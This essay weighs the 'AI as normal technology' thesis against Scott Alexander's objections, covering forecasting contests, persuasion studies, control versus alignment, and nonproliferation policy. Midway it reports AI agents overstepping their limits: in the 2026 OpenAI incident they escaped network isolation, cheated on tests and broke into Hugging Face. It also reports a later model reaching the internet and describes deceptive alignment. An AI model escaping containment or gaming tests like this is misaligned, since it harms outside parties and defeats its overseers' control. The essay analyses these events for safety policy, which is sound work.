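Comparing prehistoric and modern people shows that tools and knowledge matter enormously, but it can't show that biology doesn't matter, because their brains are nearly the same. Learning what a better brain would add would require comparing different brains with the same tools.

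Speed also doesn't explain every case in which AI has far outperformed people. For about a decade, the best methods in a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold brought the score close to 90 by 2020. The earlier teams had computers, years of training and enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that has made the biologists who use it better at biology.

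That reply could be made about any AI, which weakens it. Alexander took his comparison between intelligence and size from a satirical 2017 paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, in which Garfinkel and colleagues use common objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. One of their arguments is that a person standing on top of a train is larger than the train.

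The joke about the train mocks the comparison of AI with people who use AI. If every machine counts as part of the person using it, no machine can outperform that person, however capable it becomes. The comparison is informative only if the person adds something, so a fair test would measure whether people using an AI do better than the same AI alone. In chess, adding a person hardly improves the results.

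### The two predictions and the case for a human limit

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

Their reason is "irreducible error", the part of any error that comes from chance and no forecaster could remove. For example, Narayanan said in his keynote that no intelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are similar, and that people already perform them about as well as possible.

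Alexander agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. He says the psychologist Philip Tetlock first seriously investigated forecasting skill around 1985 and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015, the forecasting website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Alexander argues that anyone who had tried to name the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since it may be closer to its limit than most skills.

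In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they did not mean that forecasting accuracy has a fixed limit. Better polls produce better forecasts, and AI research could improve the training of human forecasters. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't give a decisive advantage to whoever can do the most computation, because a trained team with simple tools can extract almost everything useful from the available information.

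This answers Alexander's historical argument, because better tools and training produced the improvements he lists. It also makes the prediction harder to refute, since human teams can keep adopting new tools. But if the prediction is right, we should still see AI catch up with the best human teams as it gets better at forecasting, and then not keep pulling ahead.

### The record on forecasting

AI has now roughly caught up with expert human forecasters, but it was still behind as recently as mid-2025. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The models appeared to beat the general crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

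A Metaculus contest comes closest to the essay's wording because it compares AI with a team of trained people. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, compete against the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots. In spring 2026 the two teams answered 99 questions in common, and the professionals had three days for each.

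For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability the bots gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave to it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the typical shortfall in the bots' probabilities.

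| Round | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for what happened, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead in the last two rounds could easily be due to luck. In the spring, the 95 percent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been anywhere from about 5 percent worse to 2 percent better. Still, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer, although people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, and Wilson reports that a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

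The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI with superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters were 0.017 points ahead of the best models, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected a tie for November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that a specialized system was already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same test.

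By July 2026 several AI systems had reached the level of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgement about one-off events. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

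The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. The superforecasters made them in 2024, and the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of later questions to compare the superforecasters with new models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI keeps improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for the fall.

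The market questions raise a different doubt, because forecasters are shown the current market price with each question. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten that price. If so, an AI could match the superforecasters on these questions largely by staying close to the market price. The result also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is little left to gain, though markets also have limits.

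Live contests avoid the frozen baseline. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers AI close to competing with the best human forecasters, a year after writing that it couldn't. On 20 August 2026, with the Metaculus Cup still under way, a bot led with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI held five of the top ten places.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He is more cautious about conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. These matter most for policy, since a government wants to know what would happen if it passed a law. Experts told him that AI was still worse at these forecasts than top superforecasters.

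Alexander also argues that both people and AI seem to fall short of the limit in forecasting AI progress. He says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, within the year, but it did. One surprise is weak evidence, and some experts dispute that there is a pattern. But if forecasters keep missing in the same direction, they could correct for it, so that part of their error is reducible.

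The essay's prediction about forecasting still holds, because no contest has shown AI clearly ahead of a team of trained people. But it looks much less safe than it did in 2025, when professional forecasters had a large lead. The change between the spring and summer rounds was too small to show whether AI has plateaued or is about to move ahead. The contest questions cover business, technology and sport as well as geopolitics, so they test a broader skill than the essay's prediction covers.

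These contests don't settle whether people add anything to the best AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* favors superforecasters working with AI over either alone. If such teams keep beating the AI they use, that will strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability. But if the teams do best by copying the AI, forecasting will have become like chess, where human help no longer improves the best programs' play.

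### The record on persuasion

The persuasion prediction is harder to test because it concerns people acting against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Success at these tasks doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

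The same objection applies to much of the newer research. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in about 64 percent of the cases where their persuasiveness differed. But the human debaters it was compared with had no special training, and the participants had nothing to lose by changing their opinions.

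*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) tested persuasion with money at stake. People took an online quiz and earned more for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them toward a right or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person with a financial incentive to succeed or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AI succeeded more often at steering people toward both right and wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less.

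This is the better evidence against the prediction, since the participants acted against their financial interest. But the evidence doesn't directly refute it, because they lost only small sums, they didn't know that the advice would cost them money, and the human persuaders weren't professionals. A proper test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or con artists when the victim has a lot to lose, but researchers can't ethically run one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

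Evidence of AI's influence outside the laboratory is mixed. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI hadn't happened, but that the harm from chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions had surprised most observers. News reports have linked chatbots to several suicides. If a chatbot contributed to such a death, the harm was as grave as persuasion can cause, but the case would be little evidence of whether a trained human manipulator would have had less influence. Persuasive skill may matter less than a chatbot's ability to talk to a lonely person every night for months, and to millions of others at the same time.

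Scale also matters for Alexander's argument about red tape. An AI no more persuasive than a good lobbyist could still put great pressure on a drug regulator if a company ran thousands of copies, each with unlimited time to prepare. But the company's opponents could run copies too. Narayanan and Kapoor already see this happening in law, where AI helps both sides produce more work without much benefit to society. Faster lobbying might change the rules for cancer drugs, or it might only increase the amount of material officials have to review.

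## Whether the main dangers arise only once AI is deployed

Slow institutions protect people from AI only if AI has to go through those institutions to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it does, since their fourth premise is that harms arise mainly when AI is deployed.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to catastrophe into two steps. An AI's growing capabilities first give it power, and it then uses that power in ways people can't stop. Those who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about blocking the first step, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals (alignment). Narayanan and Kapoor instead focus on stopping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

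### Why a badly behaved system should fail early

In one thought experiment, an AI seizes the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a more ordinary example, a robot sent to a store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and people would shut it down and redesign it. It would never get control of a factory, because organizations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well.

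Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces often strengthen this filter. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its license. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the filter works badly when nobody can trace a harm to a product. Researchers still dispute how much damage social media algorithms do, and the companies that run them have had less reason to make them safer.

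How well the filter works also depends on how often a system misbehaves. If it misbehaves in 1 percent of tasks, a trial of 300 tasks has about a 95 percent chance of exposing the problem. If it misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks, the same trial has only a 0.3 percent chance, and a company that then gives it a million tasks should expect about ten failures. How much those failures matter depends on what the system has the power to do, so Narayanan and Kapoor also want limits on that power.

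### Keeping control without solving alignment

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because any harmful plan exists only in the user's head or in other software. An AI strict enough to stop the criminals would also refuse many honest users. The better defenses are at the receiving end: email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training. These defenses developed over decades against human attackers, and they don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

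Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kinds of defenses to work against an AI that pursues the wrong goals without a criminal directing it. They add principles from engineering and computer security. A system should have access only to the data and tools its task requires. Auditors should test it before people rely on it and periodically afterwards, and monitoring should alert someone when it departs from expected behavior. Fail-safes should return it to a safe state when something goes wrong, and people should be able to undo its actions. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything automatically or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

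Limiting what an AI can access works whatever its goals are, so people could use such limits to keep control without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor still support alignment training, which has made chatbots less offensive and deters casual wrongdoers.

### Systems that behave well until they have power

A more capable robot with the same bad goal might obey traffic laws whenever its owner was watching. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such a system would never misbehave in a trial, so a longer trial wouldn't reveal the bad goal.

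Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, which an employer can't do with a dishonest employee, and they can use other AI systems to detect deception. They can also layer several defenses. If three defenses fail independently and each stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three.

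That calculation is reasonable for accidents but too optimistic for a determined adversary, who can keep trying and will look for a weakness the defenses share. Even with independent defenses, a thousand attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Someone therefore has to detect the early failed attempts and act on them.

### Criminals and intelligence services

Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, agrees that control matters while AI is close to human ability. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. He accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never advanced much further, but he expects it to.

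To explain what would change, he borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security problems by whether your adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password and caution about strange emails will probably protect you from anyone else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad.

Alexander argues that ordinary computer security relies on three assumptions. The first is that defenders know whom and what they can trust; a spam filter, for example, isn't secretly working against its owner. The second is that attackers spend less on any one target than a state could. The third is that attackers can't permanently escape or overturn the legal system. Intelligence agencies can't rely on any of these assumptions, so they also work hard to make sure their own employees aren't enemy spies. Alexander sees alignment as the equivalent precaution for AI.

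The comparison is less one-sided than he suggests. Intelligence agencies vet their staff, but they also restrict each employee to the files the job requires, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The joke also depends on an adversary far more capable than the defenders, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders with AI of their own to keep up. But the assumption that you can trust what is already inside your network can be wrong long before anyone builds a superintelligence, as it was at OpenAI in 2026.

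### The Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Its agents (copies working on separate tasks) were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

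| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal server; OpenAI blocks the known routes and rebuilds it, but the agents find new ones |
| 10–12 July | The agents find leaked credentials online and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
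| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and says so publicly |

The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and took full control of at least one server, but OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. Still, a model that no customer had used harmed an outside company, and no check between testing and release could have prevented this.

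The incident also differed from the paperclip robot story, in which people see the bad behavior and correct it. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced it. Staff saw the first signs in May, but word did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. The test itself made matters worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 percent were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

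Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that agents trained to maximize a single score over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. OpenAI's model had broader training than that, but its agents were both ineffective and dangerous. Many already had the correct answer and kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed that the grading program required more. This earned them no points, which shows that an agent can harm others even when its effort does nothing for its own task.

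Other facts favor Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also wasn't running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own defenses also worked, though late. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies were in touch. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the repairs, including alerts that now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

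In a later experiment, OpenAI ran the models with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software, and they became more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. This is weaker support for control without alignment than it seems, because written instructions restrain a model only if it follows them, and getting a model to follow instructions is part of alignment. Alignment also helped during the incident itself, when some agents refused to join in and one wrote in its reasoning that the hacking was "clearly unethical."

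Transformer, a publication about AI, called the incident a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, while Tech Policy Press argued that it showed that companies need to secure the internet together. These readings are compatible, since the models did something their makers didn't want and weak security let them do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own.

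The agents were far less skilled than an intelligence service. They exploited several weaknesses in combination but invented no wholly new way of hacking, according to an expert Scientific American interviewed. They also crashed a server, got in each other's way and wrote down their plans where OpenAI could later read them. The incident shows that a persistent but rather clumsy adversary can defeat incomplete safeguards, but it can't show whether complete ones would hold against an AI that was trying to stay hidden.

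### The September pause

OpenAI tightened its controls after July and paused some training for two weeks in August. Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades weren't enough. On 20 September, a research model was practicing web searches on an offline copy of the web when it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet.

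The training run had a safety case, a structured argument that it was safe to go ahead. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), this argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

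Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that human reviewers received the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it. OpenAI rated the incident less severe than the earlier ones, and its public products kept running normally. The company also decided not to restart the affected run, even though the training already penalized this kind of escape. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

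This time the risk arose before release but apparently did no harm to anyone outside. Ordinary safeguards partly contained it, because people learned of the breach quickly and eventually stopped the run. Whether two and a half hours is quick enough depends on the model. In July the agents took about a day to go from leaked credentials to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a similar delay would have left time to stop them, but a faster attacker might need only minutes.

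Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after someone mistakenly left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic found three such cases in a review of more than 141,000 test runs, and that two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but these two companies didn't, so the defenses of the targeted organizations can't be the only ones.

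### When the laboratory is the first user

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had, in effect, already deployed these models by giving them computers, tools and an accidental route to the internet, and that it should have limited their access. This is a fair reading of their argument, which has always been more about how much power AI systems are given than about when they are released. But if training and testing count as deployment, the premise that the main dangers arise only after deployment no longer shows that the speed of AI development is irrelevant to the risks, because the company that builds a system can start using it at once.

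OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Researchers who use a model this early may therefore be working with one that has been through fewer checks than the version customers get.

A company can set up its own version of the filter. In July 2026 OpenAI described giving some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to behave this way. The approach worked without a breakthrough in alignment, though it depended on OpenAI watching the model closely and being willing to stop.

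OpenAI's policies have moved in the same direction. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covered models it released and applied to internal use only in some cases. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* stated that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

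Narayanan and Kapoor recommend most of these measures, but their premise implies applying them later. The measures matter most if AI takes over AI research, because doing that work would give a model much of what access limits are meant to deny it, such as large amounts of computing power and its successor's code. A model with the wrong goals could weaken the tests its successor has to pass, even without access to the internet or customers. According to OpenAI, the agents in July cheated on a test, which is much less serious, but in the process they gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

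## Resilience or restriction when forecasts conflict

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows how fast a takeoff would be, or whether one will happen. In their fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor propose starting with policies that help whichever forecast is right. Few people would object to that, but it doesn't settle what to do about policies that would help if one forecast is right and do harm if the other is.

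### Harms from people who use AI

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list the harms they would prioritize. AI could entrench discrimination, eliminate jobs in particular occupations, worsen working conditions and widen inequality. It could also concentrate power, weaken the free press and make mass surveillance easier. In each case, people or organizations cause the harm by using AI for their own ends. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanization, harsh working conditions and exploitation. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such harms could end humanity but consider them extremely serious.

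Narayanan and Kapoor also think safety researchers pay too much attention to what models could do and too little to what people do with them. For example, very little is known about how attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it contains only what journalists heard about and chose to cover. They want more funding for research on such questions and for joint projects between researchers who disagree.

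Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, says the supposed neglect is the reverse of the truth. By his account, papers on "normal" concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported over 400 people working on responsible AI, while he puts the number of alignment researchers at all companies combined at about 125, a rough figure he got by taking a quarter of a 2022 projection. But both complaints can be correct, because studying biased hiring software doesn't show how criminals use chatbots.

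### Why they reject probabilities of catastrophe

People who plan for AI catastrophes often multiply the cost of a disaster by its probability and compare the result with the cost of prevention. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance is 10 percent, the restriction is worth $50 billion and a government should adopt it. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the restriction is worth only $500 million. The restriction's benefit equals its cost when the chance is 2 percent.

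Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters' estimates often differ by this much or more and rest only on personal judgement. Nobody can say how much society would lose by restricting AI either, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely. Some people also treat human extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, and on that view even a tiny probability can justify almost any policy.

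Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restriction on political grounds. Requiring a license to build a model limits people's freedom, while paying for better defenses does not. In their view, a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. Alexander doubts that they apply the principle evenly, and challenges them to show that rules against AI discrimination would pass the same test.

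"AI as Normal Technology" favors policies that help whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming, but applying this rule still requires some estimate of probabilities. A government can't decide how much to spend on a policy just from knowing that it helps in either future. Suppose two programs cost the same. One would do 1 unit of good in either future, while the other would do 10 units if an explosion is coming and none if it isn't. The second is the better buy if the chance of an explosion is above 10 percent, so a government that always picks the first is acting as if the chance were lower.

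### The asteroid and the nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the uncertainty about it comes from gaps in knowledge that further research or observation could close. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2 percent reflected gaps in their measurements, which further observations closed. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, however, most of the uncertainty concerns events that haven't happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

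A risk is speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could determine whether it is. Under this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk and nuclear war is not. Misalignment is also speculative, because the argument that it poses a risk rests on assumptions about AI that may be false and that researchers can investigate.

Alexander's first objection is that this distinction fails. Forecasters can't agree on the probability of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. There has been one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would keep to that rate if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on live television. Either forecast could also depend on a single unknown fact, such as whether China's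 leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AIs will behave like agents. Alexander accepts that AI is harder to forecast but thinks the difference is one of degree. He adds that the harms Narayanan and Kapoor prioritize are speculative too, since nobody is sure whether AI will erode social trust.

He is right that there is no sharp line, but a difference of degree can still affect how money should be spent. When inexpensive research can show whether a danger is real, it makes sense to fund it before expensive precautions. More telescope time cost far less than a mission to deflect YR4 would have. The astronomers also had seven years, and a fast takeoff might leave much less time.

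### Waiting for proof in early 2020

Alexander's second objection is that acting on the distinction, even if it held, would repeat the mistake many people made about COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and extrapolated. "Base-raters" thought that very bad scenarios seldom happen, even if they couldn't say exactly why this one wouldn't. Predicting a global pandemic still required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China. Cowen wasn't sure who was right but was becoming more worried.

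Alexander thinks governments should have acted on their best guess. He accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of tacitly assuming that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. He acknowledges that some scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, come to nothing, and asks only that people weigh each one with the best tools they have.

The strength of this comparison depends on how fast AI would advance. If cases double every three days, a government that waits 30 days for proof faces an outbreak about a thousand times larger. Delay would be similarly dangerous in a fast takeoff, but a slow one would leave time to watch and respond. So the example should worry people who already think a fast takeoff is plausible, but it gives everyone else little reason to change their minds.

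The pandemic analogy is also a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who never propose doing nothing. Alexander notes that they make no explicit recommendation here and that he is interpreting them. They want research into the risks, early warning systems and a readiness to change course. In the analogy, they would have paid for testing and stockpiled masks in January but opposed a lockdown until the evidence was stronger. The disagreement is over measures that are costly and might come too late if governments wait.

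### Preparing for a distant risk

Alexander thinks preparation should start now even if superintelligence is generations away. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date, but he guesses from their comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they mean 50 to 100 years. He lists problems that earlier generations let get worse: the $36 trillion US federal debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, unaffordable housing in big cities, and too little nuclear power to do much about climate change. He concedes that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early efforts are less likely to work. Still, he thinks a few common-sense steps are worthwhile if the danger will arrive within our children's lifetimes.

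Alexander's examples support his argument less than they seem to. People could have built more houses or prescribed fewer antibiotics decades ago without any new ideas, whereas nobody agrees on what would make a superintelligence safe. His nuclear power example even supports the opposite case. He wishes that earlier generations had at least "not sabotaged" the nuclear power they had, which is a complaint about holding back a useful technology, the same mistake Narayanan and Kapoor fear with AI.

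### Four groups of resilience measures

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens describe four ways to govern a new technology. Regulators can analyze risks in advance or take precautions against them, or they can rely on liability and resilience to deal with harm after it occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that the first two approaches suit AI badly, because its risks are very hard to identify before people use it. Liability works better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss, and the threat of lawsuits may deter useful work.

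The remaining option is resilience, which means preparing society for shocks such as an accident, an attack, the theft of a company's model or a sudden jump in what terrorists can do. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press; fair labor markets | Still helps |
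| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks; technical experts in government; transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems | Still helps |
| Defending against particular dangers | Early warning systems; reporting of harmful incidents; protection for whistleblowers; incentives for software makers to use AI in defense | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and the control of it | Open release of models; competition between companies; several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

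They recommend pursuing the fourth group too, though "cautiously", and with a readiness to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

The fourth group of measures doesn't meet the paper's own standard, which is that a policy should stay helpful, or at least harmless, if its assumptions prove wrong. Some of these measures would also be easier to reverse than others, since a government can merge its regulators again but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

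### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments can restrict chip exports, require licenses to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open-weight models. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify it.) Nonproliferation looks attractive if superintelligence is possible, because a government can watch a handful of companies much more easily than thousands.

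Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction can't work for long. Many organizations have published their methods, states can afford even the most expensive training run, and costs keep falling. Criminals can ignore licenses. Enforcement would have to become steadily more draconian and would require more international cooperation than has ever existed.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restricting AI would make society more fragile. If most products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers worldwide in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce is unprepared when a model leaks. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers can examine those models closely.

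Narayanan and Kapoor extend the criticism to product design. They would leave control at the lowest possible level, with the people who deploy and use AI. Some developers instead want the model to decide whether a request is malicious, which it could do better with access to more of the user's private data, such as web search history. This design gives AI systems more access and discretion, the kind of power that would make a superintelligence dangerous.

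Alexander calls part of this a strawman. His group doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies unregulated, and it expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones. He says most real proposals would regulate large companies or bind countries by treaty, such as a US-China agreement to slow down, and that this would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control.

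He also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. A government trying to cut off money to terrorists would clearly rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Central control makes it easier to act against a known enemy, but it also leaves everyone more exposed if the center fails, as when large banks dragged the economy down with them in 2008.

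His most serious point is that Narayanan and Kapoor, who hope to give defenders an advantage by giving them good AI, assume that this AI is on the defenders' side. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs for protection against each other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other.

### One open-weight model seen from both sides

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic published a report a month later arguing that the release created a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic screens requests to its own models and can close a customer's account, but nobody can do either for a downloaded model. Researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful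 requests. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so governments can intervene only at a few chokepoints.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would object most to the permanence of such a release, because people can't take the model back if they later discover that it can do something terrible. Each release also gives every rival a free starting point, which would make an agreement to slow down harder to enforce.

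On the normal technology view, the same release lets a small company or a university run, study and adapt a capable model without permission from one of a few giant suppliers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* adds that open models give defenders the same abilities that attackers can already use. Hugging Face has an interest in this debate because it hosts open models, but it also has some experience of being attacked, as the victim of July's break-in.

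Suppose a government compromises by letting a company publish its model's weights only after six months in which approved defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses. This gives people who fear losing control of AI only a short delay before a permanent release. It also lets officials and a large company decide who counts as a defender, which would trouble people who fear concentrated power, and the small firms that most need help are unlikely to be approved. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from conflicts like this that compromise is unlikely to work.

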